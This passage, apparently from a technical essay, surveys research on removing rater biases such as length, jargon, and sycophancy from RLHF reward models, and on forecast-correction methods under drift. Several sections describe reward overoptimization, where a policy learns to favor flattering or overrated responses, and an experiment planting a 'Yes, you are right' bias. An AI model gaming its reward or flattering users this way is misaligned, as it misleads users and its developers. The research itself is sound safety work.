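The rater exaggerates B's lead but ranks the answers correctly, and the correction reverses the ranking. If l and u are independent and normally distributed, the correction lowers the share of randomly chosen pairs ranked correctly from 94% to 80%. It also raises the mean squared error from 0.09 (0.3²) to 0.36 (0.6²). In this setup, zeroing the weight reduces the squared error only if raters overvalue length by more than length is really worth. Improving the ranking requires an even larger excess. Subtracting only the excess of 0.3 would work best, but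 the developer would need outcomes or other independent evidence of quality to do that.

Preference labels alone can't determine whether raters should value a cue. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) sets an explicit rule that choosing the longer response is acceptable if its content is better, and is length bias if its content is the same or worse. This is sensible for padding, but the paper's table also marks choosing the shorter of two equally good responses as implausible. Many readers would choose the shorter one to save time.

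The right length also depends on the request, and *Following Length Constraints* argues that many prompts leave it unclear. It therefore recommends stating a length limit in the prompt and testing whether the model respects it, so that nobody has to decide afterwards how much weight to give length.

### Five cues in controlled pairs

In ordinary data, length and content change together. Researchers can separate them by rewriting a response so that, ideally, only its length changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method for five cues: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

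They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to strengthen one cue, and then rewrite it again to remove the cue. To add jargon, for instance, GPT-4o turned a plain sentence about blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis." They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 questions for each cue. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

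The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on a public dataset called Skywork. They also tested three general-purpose models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose the more structured version almost 90% of the time, but people also strongly favored it. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, while the general-purpose judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

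Averaged over the five cues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this rate "miscalibration," although it doesn't measure whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It also counts a tiny difference in scores as a full preference.

Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistency among the human voters. The study's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three voters flipping coins would score 75% on average. The actual rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Votes on individual pairs were therefore about as consistent as chance, and even an ideal reward model would have disagreed with many of the majorities. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

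To reduce the bias, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither response had the cue. They had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected response and kept that response labeled as rejected, which gave them 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each cue. Further training on these pairs teaches a reward model that the cue doesn't make a worse response better. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

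| Cue | Change in how often reward models chose the version with the cue | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

All of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. For the other three cues, disagreement rose by 1.7 points on average, well within the margin of error. The largest gain, on vagueness, calls for the most caution because the researchers judged those pairs themselves, while paid participants judged the rest.

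The increases for sycophancy and structure probably occurred because the cue appears only in the losing response of each new pair, so the reward model can learn a negative weight instead of a weight of zero. That helps when the original weight is far too high. But the reward models already weighted structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so lowering both weights moved the models away from people's choices.

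Kim and colleagues use a more selective approach. When a reward model scores a longer response A above a shorter response B, they create several versions of A with the same meaning but a different length. If most of these versions score below B, they attribute the original preference to length. They then add a training pair in which A, cut to B's length, is labeled worse than B, along with pairs of equally long responses in which one has worse content. These pairs don't penalize length in general. However, the method assumes that any preference between equally long responses reflects their content, which would be false for a reward model that also rewards flattery.

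### Bias in the labels and bias that the reward model adds

A reward model may favor length because raters did, or because training exaggerated a weaker tendency in the labels. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports test results that can be used to roughly separate these two causes. In test pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, people preferred the longer response in 58% of cases and the shorter one in 40%, and the responses were equally long in the rest. A standard reward model agreed with people 80.1% of the time when they had preferred the longer response, but only 58.7% when they had preferred the shorter one.

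Excluding ties in length, these figures imply that the reward model chose the longer response 64% of the time and people chose it 59% of the time. Most of the model's preference for longer responses therefore comes from the labels, and training added about 5 points. This increase could occur even if the model gives length no more weight than people do. Like the linear models of judges, a reward model removes random error, so it applies a mild preference more consistently than the raters who had it.

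Bharadwaj and colleagues found a larger gap between labels and reward models. In the 2,500 Skywork training pairs they examined, raters had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it, and the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. In the controlled pairs, a cue had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Raters may have preferred the more expert answer, which tended to contain more jargon, and the reward models then apparently learned to reward the jargon itself.

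The preference for length differs in the same way between natural and controlled pairs. In Zhao and colleagues' data, people chose the longer response in most cases, but in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, they chose it only a third of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues had told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so it could add little except padding. The two studies used different people and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the apparent preference for length in ordinary labels is a preference for the information that comes with it. If so, setting the weight on length to zero would remove both preferences.

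Checking only the labels can also miss a length bias. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report that the chosen responses in the Skywork data are shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707 with the prompt included. A standard reward model trained on these pairs still tended to give longer responses higher scores on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.53. Some of this correlation may be justified, if the longer responses in the benchmark were better. Raters may also have chosen the longer response in many of the training pairs, despite the averages.

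The distinction matters because comparing a reward model with people's choices reveals only the bias that training added. For formatting, Bharadwaj and colleagues take people's choices as the standard, so they count a reward model as accurate when it picks the structured version almost 90% of the time. Li, Cheng and colleagues take 50% as the ideal when two responses differ only in format. Their standard reward model chose the version with a list 92.5% of the time, and they count the excess over 50% as bias.

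### Newer ways to remove a cue

A simple correction adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average score of responses with similar lengths and subtracts it. A refined version, which fits a local regression instead, raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. If longer responses really are better, though, the subtraction also removes the increase in average score that reflects their quality.

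**Fitting a curve.** Zhao and colleagues correct the reward model during training. They first train a standard reward model, then fit a curve to its scores by training a small neural network to predict them from length alone. They then continue training the reward model to fit the labels while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks, so the curve is updated as the bias shrinks. The fitted curve was close to a straight line for short responses, flattened for medium ones and became erratic for long ones, so subtracting a fixed amount per word would have corrected some lengths too much and others too little.

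Agreement with people rose from 58.7% to 67.4% where they had preferred the shorter response, but fell from 80.1% to 71.2% where they had preferred the longer one. Overall agreement dropped from 70.8% to 69.0%. By the same calculation as before, the corrected model chose the longer response about 55% of the time, less often than people did. The method therefore removed more than the bias that training had added. It is unclear whether the extra reduction helped, because the tests described in the study's setup use people's labels and the length-controlled AlpacaEval, both of which are based on preferences.

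**Penalizing information about the cue.** A correlation can be zero even when a cue has a strong effect. If a reward model favors medium-length responses and marks down both very short and very long ones, for example, the two tendencies can cancel. Li, Cheng and colleagues therefore use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another and is zero only if they are independent. Their objective is

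information about preferences − λ × information about the cue,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither quantity can be calculated exactly, so the method uses approximations. The first becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry training loss. For the second, a small classifier looks at the reward model's internal representation of two responses and tries to tell whether the chosen one is longer. Training penalizes the reward model for making this easy. The scores are calculated from the representation, so they can't contain more information about length than it does.

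This method is stronger than setting one weight to zero because it pushes the representation to drop anything that helps the classifier guess length, including the amount of useful detail. In practice, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

Li, Cheng and colleagues tested their method by using each reward model to train a policy, then testing the policy on nine sets of questions, most with known answers. When training started from Llama 3.1 8B, the policy trained with their method averaged 66.2%, compared with 63.3% for one trained with an existing reward model based on the same data. Almost 90% of this gain came from three of the nine sets, which cover reading comprehension, trivia and following instructions. Scores rose by 0.2 points in school math and 1.8 in programming. The method therefore did not visibly reduce correctness overall, but the gains are hard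 to attribute to removing the influence of length because so much of the correlation with length remained.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted a bias by adding "Yes, you are right" to the start of some responses in the training data. In one version, the phrase appeared in 40% of pairs, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen response. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse response began with the phrase. The standard model picked the better response in 82.6% of these pairs and the corrected model in 88.6%. The planted phrase meets all the conditions for ignoring a cue because it is easy to detect, has nothing to do with the rest of the response, and deserves no credit, whereas real flattery usually runs through the whole answer.

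**Letting raters edit the weights.** In the methods so far, the developer decides which cues are illegitimate. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask the person whose preferences they are modeling. A language model first lists reasons why someone might choose each option and condenses them into 10 to 15 named qualities, such as "emotional depth" for movies. A linear model then estimates how much weight the person gives each quality. In one version of the experiment, people saw three inferences after every choice and could affirm or remove each one. A removed inference counts as zero in an average, and the final weight is pulled toward that average, so removal reduces the weight but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

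About 450 people made 20 choices each between responses to moral dilemmas, and a similar number chose between movies. Having people affirm and remove inferences about their preferences improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas. For movies, it made no significant difference (−0.7 points), yet people still preferred the edited description of their tastes. So people's sense that a description is right is weak evidence that it predicts their choices better. The test used people's own choices, so it can't show whether their judgments became more accurate. For example, someone who enjoys flattery without noticing it has no reason to remove its influence.

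The researchers also applied the first step to AI responses, but did not ask people to edit anything. The qualities they identified included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. On average, the other qualities could predict 46% of the variation in each one, compared with 10–17% for dilemmas, movies and wines. Removing conciseness from a model of preferences for AI responses would therefore also remove some of the weight on other qualities.

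**Finding cues that nobody listed.** A developer has to suspect a cue before removing it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. To test a reason, they add the behavior it names to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. They use the results to train the language model to propose better reasons. On one reward model, 48% of the best version's proposals passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

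The researchers identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. These included rewarding padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details, overconfident wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. In their example of the last bias, the response adds a confidence of "80–90%" that nothing in the prompt supports, which is clearly bad. But a well-founded range makes a forecast more useful, and a reward model that learned to ignore all such ranges would be worse. The study also used a language model, GPT-5.5, to help filter the candidate biases, so GPT-5.5's own biases could influence which cues the method removes.

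He and colleagues then added these habits to rejected responses and retrained the reward models, as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a benchmark of reward-model exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the habits accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, was the closest thing to a test against outcomes. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 1.7 points for one reward model and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two.

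Outcomes can also show whether superficial cues deserve any weight. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, had AI judges compare the answers of 10 to 27 models on five benchmarks with known solutions. The judges' rankings were close to the rankings by accuracy, and correcting for style hardly changed them. In 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges had to rely on superficial cues. Rankings based on these pairs alone still correlated with accuracy (Kendall's τ of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs). Models that were right more often evidently also wrote better-looking answers. Appearance is therefore useful evidence for ranking models, but it may be much less useful for choosing between two responses from the same model, as a reward model does during training.

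## When the bias changes over time or under optimization

Suppose a company's sales forecasts are always 1 unit too low, so the company adds 1 to each. Then a new forecaster without this bias takes over. The corrected forecasts are now 1 unit too high on average, and their mean squared error is 1 higher than it would be without the correction. If the new forecaster were instead 0.6 units too low, the corrected forecasts would be only 0.4 too high, so correcting would still help. Once the bias falls below 0.5, correcting makes the forecasts worse.

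Theil's correction assumes that new judgments relate to outcomes in the same way the old ones did. Preference data can violate this assumption in more ways than sales forecasts can, because developers use the judgments to change the responses raters see next.

### How much change a correction can survive

Blanc calculates how far the judgments may move before an outdated correction does more harm than good. If the average judgment has moved by Δ and nothing else has changed, the corrected judgments are off by b·Δ, which adds b²·Δ² to the squared error. Leaving the judgments alone keeps their mean bias and slope bias. The two options are equally good when

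change in the mean = √(mean bias + slope bias) / b.

If the correlation between judgments and outcomes has changed instead, the old slope is wrong, and this adds the squared change in r times sA². The break-even point is then

change in the correlation = √(mean bias + slope bias) / sA.

Every term on the right side of both formulas describes the period after the change. The table applies the formulas to the two raters from the section on Theil's correction, who guess what percentage of a program's tests will pass.

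| | Strongly biased rater | Weakly biased rater |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias + slope bias after the change | 645 | 2 |
| Break-even change in the average guess | 85 points | 1.6 points |
| Break-even change in the correlation | More than is possible | 0.13 |

Corrections for large biases can tolerate more change because they remove more error, and an outdated correction does harm only when it adds more error than it removes. For the strongly biased rater, the correction removes 645 units of squared error. The slope of 0.3 also helps, since a 10-point shift in this rater's guesses moves the corrected guesses by only 3 points. The rater's average guess would have to move by about 85 points before the correction did harm. It can't have moved that far, because it is now 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

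However, this protection depends on the bias that remains after the change. Suppose the strongly biased rater takes a course and loses both biases, and the guesses then have the right average and spread and an error of 80. The old formula, 29 + 0.3 × J, would make them 6 points too low on average and compress their spread, raising the error to 138. A developer needs some recent outcomes to show with the thresholds that an old correction is safe, and with enough recent outcomes it would be simpler to fit a new line.

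Blanc's formulas also cover only one change at a time and leave out estimation error. A new forecaster will usually differ from the old one in average, spread and correlation at once, and these changes can add up or cancel out.

### Giving recent cases more weight

*Discounted regression* fits a line, as Theil's correction does, but gives recent cases more weight. With a discount factor of 1.1, each case counts 1.1 times as much as the one before it, so in monthly data a year-old case counts about a third as much as the latest one.

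In *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression*, Goodwin tested both methods on 100 people's extrapolations of artificial series. Some series were stable and others changed, and both kinds had low-noise and high-noise versions. Theil's correction worked best on noisy series but seriously reduced accuracy on some of the others. Discounted regression significantly improved forecasts where the underlying pattern changed or became clearer over time, and it never made the original forecasts significantly worse. According to Blanc, it was significantly more accurate than Theil's correction on low-noise series. On high-noise series the two did about equally well, except that discounted regression was better when a trend reversed and worse when a trend continued in a straight line.

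Discounting older cases reduces the effective sample size. In a long record, a discount factor of γ makes the estimate about as precise as one from (γ + 1)/(γ − 1) equally weighted cases. That is 21 cases for a factor of 1.1 and 11 for 1.2, the largest factor Goodwin considered. Discounting does little harm for the strongly biased rater, who needed only four cases for correction to help. The weakly biased rater needed 83, which is more than either factor can provide, however long the record.

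Blanc's own study is less favorable to discounting. It covers 175 series of monthly cash flows from 41 subsidiaries of one corporation, with about 113,000 expert forecasts over six years. Blanc fitted each correction to earlier months and tested it on the last twelve, adding each month to the data once its outcome was known. One version learned the discount factor by trying different values on recent data. Another looked for *breakpoints*, dates at which splitting the data into separate regressions improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. It then gave older cases less weight.

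The table shows regression estimates for series with low to medium variability. The basic correction uses equal weights and leaves any trend in the data. The last two columns show by how many percentage points each addition raised or lowered the error, relative to the experts' original error.

| Type of series | Number of series | Basic correction | Learned discounting | Breakpoint detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
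| Stationary | 42 | −11.4% | −0.1 | +6.1 |
| Trended | 73 | −0.4% | −5.8 | +7.3 |
| Seasonal | 15 | −8.8% | +11.7 | +9.9 |
| Trended and seasonal | 45 | +0.4% | +1.0 | +4.1 |

Breakpoint detection made the correction worse for every type of series, probably because the breaks were hard to find and each false alarm led the method to discount useful data. Another possible explanation is that there were no breaks, but Blanc thinks it unlikely that neither staff nor habits changed during six years of real forecasts.

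Learned discounting clearly helped only on series with a trend, and only while the trend was still in the data. When Blanc instead predicted changes from the last known value, which removes a steady trend, the error on these series fell by 9 points. Adding learned discounting then raised the error by 6 to 7 points. In an earlier paper on cash-flow forecasts, Blanc and Setzer found exponential weighting necessary for robust improvements. The thesis suggests that much of the benefit of this weighting came from compensating for trends.

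These estimates are less certain than their p-values imply. Each series appears in the regression once for every combination of method and forecast horizon, so the 42 stationary series produce 12,096 rows that are far from independent. The series also all come from one company.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* updates much faster, adding about half of the latest error to the next forecast. In an example from 1953, the average of two forecasts of airline passenger miles had a mean squared error of 150, and this adjustment reduced it to 103. The adjustment helped because each month's error tended to resemble the previous month's, but it fails when that pattern suddenly breaks. For example, the April forecast was 20 units too low, so the method raised May's forecast by 10. May's forecast was already 3 too high, so the adjustment made it 13 too high.

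On the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a correction factor of about 0.5 was again a good starting point. The benefit largely disappeared when the latest available error was old or the forecast was for four quarters ahead. The same would apply to preference data. If a developer learns whether a piece of advice worked six months later, that outcome can help measure a stable bias but comes too late to track one that changes quickly.

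### When a shared trend hides the bias

The cash-flow results depend heavily on trends because a trend can make a poor judge look accurate. In an artificial example from Blanc, forecasts and outcomes both rise steadily, and the fitted line is

outcome = 0.18 + 0.99 × forecast.

This is almost exactly the line an unbiased forecaster would produce. After Blanc removes the trend from both series, the slope is 0, so the forecaster knew only that the series was rising.

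To see how this happens, we add a shared component with variance v to both judgments and outcomes and assume it is unrelated to everything else. The slope becomes

b = (covariance without the trend + v) / (sJ² + v),

where sJ² is the variance of the judgments without the trend. If the covariance is 0, sJ² is 1 and v is 99, the slope is 0.99. The errors haven't changed, because the trend cancels when we subtract judgments from outcomes. But slope bias has fallen from 1 to 0.01, and Theil's formula now counts the difference as random error. The correction can no longer find a bias that is still there.

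Goodwin found that Theil's correction reduced accuracy on low-noise series with a straight trend, and attributed this to the way people extrapolate trends. Blanc offers the shared trend as another explanation.

Prompt difficulty can have the same effect in preference data as a trend. Most programs written for easy prompts pass nearly all their tests, while most written for hard prompts fail many. Raters can tell easy prompts from hard ones, so their scores will correlate with the test results across prompts even if they can't tell which of two programs for the same prompt is better.

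Suppose test results and raters' scores both have a standard deviation of 30 points between prompts, entirely because some prompts are harder than others. Among programs for the same prompt, both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation is −0.6, perhaps because raters are impressed by confident comments in buggy code. Across all programs, the correlation between scores and results is 0.84. But if both are normally distributed, raters give the better of two programs for the same prompt a higher score only about 30% of the time.

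A regression on all the programs gives a slope of 0.84, so Theil's correction would shrink the scores slightly and keep the wrong order. If the developer first subtracts each prompt's average from both scores and results, the slope is −0.6, which shows that programs with higher scores tend to do worse than others for the same prompt. Regressing the difference in test results on the difference in scores within each pair also shows this. This step is the counterpart of removing the trend, and it matters whenever a developer uses outcomes from many prompts to check judgments that will later be used to choose between responses to one prompt.

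Calendar time can have the same effect. As models improve, newer responses will tend to pass more tests and get higher ratings. Pass rates and ratings will then rise together even if raters' choices within pairs are no better than before.

### When raters change

A rater's standards can change with experience, new instructions or fatigue, and a developer can hire different raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, posted in July 2026 and revised in September, argues that long exposure to distressing material could also lead raters to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user immediately. Raters who share an employer and working conditions might all shift in the same direction.

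The paper argues mathematically that training can amplify a small bias in the labels. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, and the reward model scores the validating response 0.12 points higher. Training then multiplies the odds of that response, relative to the other, by exp(0.12/β). When β is 0.1, this factor is about 3.3, which turns even odds into a 77% chance.

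The researchers chose these values for illustration and did not measure any raters. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge that little is known about conditions in preference ranking. The paper therefore shows that a small shift could matter but not that one has occurred. The researchers also point out that testing a reward model on other labels from the same raters would not reveal such a shift.

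In another field, kidney allocation, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in people's choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

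Some of this is occasion noise. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Occasion noise alone would make them differ about equally at any interval, so some people's standards probably changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, models trained on their choices also became less accurate over time.

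Keswani and colleagues stress that neither the earlier nor the later choice is automatically right. By the fifth session, a participant may have better reasons after thinking more about kidney allocation, or may be bored and simplifying the task. The study doesn't show how fast people who rate AI responses change their judgments, because moral choices between patients are a different task and only a minority of the 1,410 people who started met the requirements for the analysis.

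Comparing judgments made close together can remove some kinds of drift. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) applies this to people who continuously score an AI agent as it acts. Their standards can shift during a session, so the method compares scores only within windows of about five seconds and ignores small differences. If a person becomes 10 points stricter over an hour, both scores in a window fall by about the same amount, so the comparison is unaffected. Ordinary preference labels already have this advantage, but it doesn't help if the rater starts to care more about warmth or less about accuracy, because that can change which response they prefer.

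### When the responses change

Even if raters stay the same, their average bias can change as training changes the responses they see. Suppose raters overrate flattering responses by 20 points and judge all others fairly. If 10% of responses are flattering, ratings are 2 points too high on average. If training raises that share to 50%, the average bias rises to 10 points, and the original 2-point correction removes only a fifth of it.

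The slope can change too. In the earlier example of occasion noise, it was 0.8 because passing moods added random error with a variance of 25 to judgments that otherwise had a variance of 100. As the policy improves, bad responses become rare, and the variance of 100 might fall to 25. The slope would then be 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5, and the old correction would exaggerate the differences between responses, even though the raters are as careful as before.

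A developer can handle these changes by collecting outcomes for a random sample of the current policy's responses. If the old data contains enough of each kind of response, weighting it to match the new mix can also work, as in Xia and colleagues' debiased method. With either approach, the developer can observe the new responses directly, so they don't have to guess how raters' minds have changed.

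### When training targets the corrected score

Training a policy on the corrected score pushes it toward responses that the score still overrates, because training makes high-scoring responses more common even when the score is wrong. Ordinary drift, such as a change of forecaster, can also make a correction too large or too small, but it doesn't systematically favor the cases where the correction fails.

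*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible responses to one prompt. The starting model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature that favors the third response.

Suppose the spurious feature is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward. The table shows how the outcome depends on training pressure, using the formula for the best policy from the first section, in which a smaller β means more pressure.

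| Training pressure | Chance of the third response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table. True quality improves at first, because the policy mainly shifts from the second response to the first. Then the policy moves to the third response, and quality falls well below where it started.

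A check on the starting model's responses would not have raised much concern, because the reward has a correlation of 0.82 with true quality across them. Theil's correction would have a positive slope of about 1.4 and would keep the third response ranked first. After training with β at 0.02, the correlation is almost −1 because the model now gives the responses with different frequencies. The raters, the reward and the quality of each response are the same as before.

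In principle, a more flexible correction could work in this example. The ideal policy changes how often a response appears based only on its reward, so for a given prompt, the average quality at each reward stays the same. A curve fitted to enough of the starting model's responses would show that quality drops at a reward of 0.64. But a trusted sample of 400 responses would include only about eight of the third kind. Real policies can also produce responses that the starting model would write less than once in a million attempts, and no sample of ordinary size would contain those.

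Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the same rise and fall in 2023, in experiments often cited as evidence of *reward overoptimization*. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the experiments were synthetic and used a larger "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that as the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward it was trained on kept rising, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. The decline could be measured exactly with the gold model, but the gold reward was not a measure of what people wanted.

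*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey published in April 2026, reports this problem in reinforcement learning, in direct preference optimization and in methods that pick the highest-scoring of several responses. Dropping the separate reward model, as direct preference optimization does, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Neither does stopping after one pass through the data, because the problem can appear before that pass is complete.

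Developers may not notice the decline from the measurements they normally watch. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward goes up, as intended, and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while quality gets worse. (It mistakenly describes the gold standard in Gao and colleagues' study as human preference, but this doesn't affect the point.) In the example above, the reward and the divergence would both look normal at every step. Only the last column of the table shows the problem, and a developer can't fill it in without an independent measure of quality.

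### Refitting, discounting and fresh labels

When raters' standards drift slowly, refitting on recent data works well if trusted labels arrive fast enough. The best amount of data to keep depends on how fast the bias changes. Suppose raters' average error grows by 1 percentage point a month, and the developer collects 100 trusted pairs a month. The raters' error has a variance of about 0.19 per pair, as in the win-rate example, where raters and checkers disagreed on a fifth of pairs.

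| Data used for the correction | Error from the small sample | Error from outdated data | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 4.4 points | 0.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Last 3 months | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Last 12 months | 1.3 points | 6.0 points | 6.1 points |

The best window in months is roughly the cube root of 2S/(m·d²), where m is the number of trusted pairs per month, S is the variance and d is the monthly change in the bias. Here that gives 3.4 months. If the bias moved by 5 points a month, the best window would be just over one month, and the typical error would still be about 5 points. The developer would then need more trusted labels, because no window would give an accurate correction.

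*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies discounting to direct preference optimization by multiplying the loss on each pair by a factor that shrinks with the pair's age. In most of the language-model experiments, a pair's weight fell by 5% with each time step of age. At that rate, data from 100 time steps carry about as much information as equally weighted data from 39.

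In one simulation of the drift, the labels gradually moved from opinions typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted the final opinions correctly in more than 60% of pairs, compared with about 55% for standard training. In other simulations, one reward model replaced another partway through the data. When nearly all the labels changed shortly before the end, discounting gained as much as 20 percentage points. When the labels didn't change at all, it did as well as standard training.

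These results are more encouraging than Blanc's, but the tests were easier. Son and colleagues created large changes, knew when they happened, and in some tests used that date to set the discount factor. Blanc had to learn the discount from a few years of real forecasts. Son and colleagues' simulations also define the latest preferences as correct. If raters become tired or start to reward flattery more, discounting will give the most weight to their worst labels.

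Continuous updating can also lag behind a change. *PREFER* (2026), a system that learns which parts of product reviews a user cares about, tracked a simulated change in preferences with a delay because feedback arrives only after each interaction. A developer can shorten the lag by updating more often, but then each update depends on fewer judgments. Methods that adjust the strength of a correction during training, such as ABC-Align, also need trusted labels that reflect the current bias.

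When the bias changes because the responses change, which policy wrote the responses matters more than how old the label is. A label collected yesterday is of little use for correcting today's policy if it compares two responses from a model released a year ago. The trusted sample should therefore consist of responses from the policy in training, chosen at random to avoid the selection problem described earlier.

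Refitting is least reliable against overoptimization, because the policy will train on the new correction too. In the three-response example, the overrated response makes up 2% of the starting model's output but 86% of the final policy's, so fresh labels would reveal the error immediately, and the developer could correct it and resume training. But the next round will favor whatever the new score overrates most, which may be equally rare in the data used to fit it. Each round removes errors that training has already made common, but may miss others.

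Combining repeated correction with less optimization pressure is safer. A developer can train in short stages, collect trusted labels on the new responses after each stage, and stop when quality as measured by those labels stops rising, even if the reward score is still going up. In the example, that would mean stopping near β = 0.1, before the policy moves to the third response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends testing the finished system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests instead of relying on a high reward. A developer who checked only the final model would find the damage, but couldn't return to an earlier stopping point without saved intermediate versions.

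The labels used for these checks have to be better than those used for training. If the policy has learned to flatter and ordinary raters enjoy flattery, new labels from those raters will make the policy appear to improve. Collecting labels more often would then only track the raters' approval more closely while the responses got worse.

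## When there is no ground truth

To check the raters, a developer needs more accurate labels than the raters' own, but for many prompts nobody can supply them. For example, no test can settle whether a condolence letter is tactful. The developer has only the raters' judgments, which reflect both the letter's quality and the raters' errors.

### Why judgments can't reveal their own bias

Suppose each judgment is a sum:

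judgment = value + bias.

Suppose a rater gives a letter 70 points. The letter may deserve 70 and the rater may be unbiased, or it may deserve 50 and the rater may have added 20 points for warmth. Any other true score is also consistent with the rating, given a bias that makes up the difference. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Several explanations predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind can't show which one is right.

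Preference labels have the same problem. In the Great Wall example, raters' choices gave the response that accepts the false premise a lead of 0.41 points. The labels fit if the raters are unbiased and the response is 0.41 points better, but they fit equally well if the response is 2.2 points worse and the raters' liking for agreement adds 2.6. We can reject the first explanation only because we know from outside the labels that the premise is false.

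Watching how people act on their experience doesn't necessarily help either. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time, but the person perceives 90% of its successes and half of its failures as successes. The person then perceives a success rate of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 66%. If the same distortion applies to the other options, this person will behave identically to an unbiased person whose options actually succeed at the perceived rates, provided both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guess which of the two is biased.

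### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this preference can't separate people's values from their errors. (This is Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, not the forecasting researcher of the same surname.) They divide a person into values and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the values into actions and contains all the person's biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The argument has four steps:

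1. Any values at all fit the behavior, given a suitable planner.
2. Some absurd combinations of values and planner are about as simple as any combination can be.
3. Every combination has an opposite, with the values and the planner both reversed, that is about equally simple.
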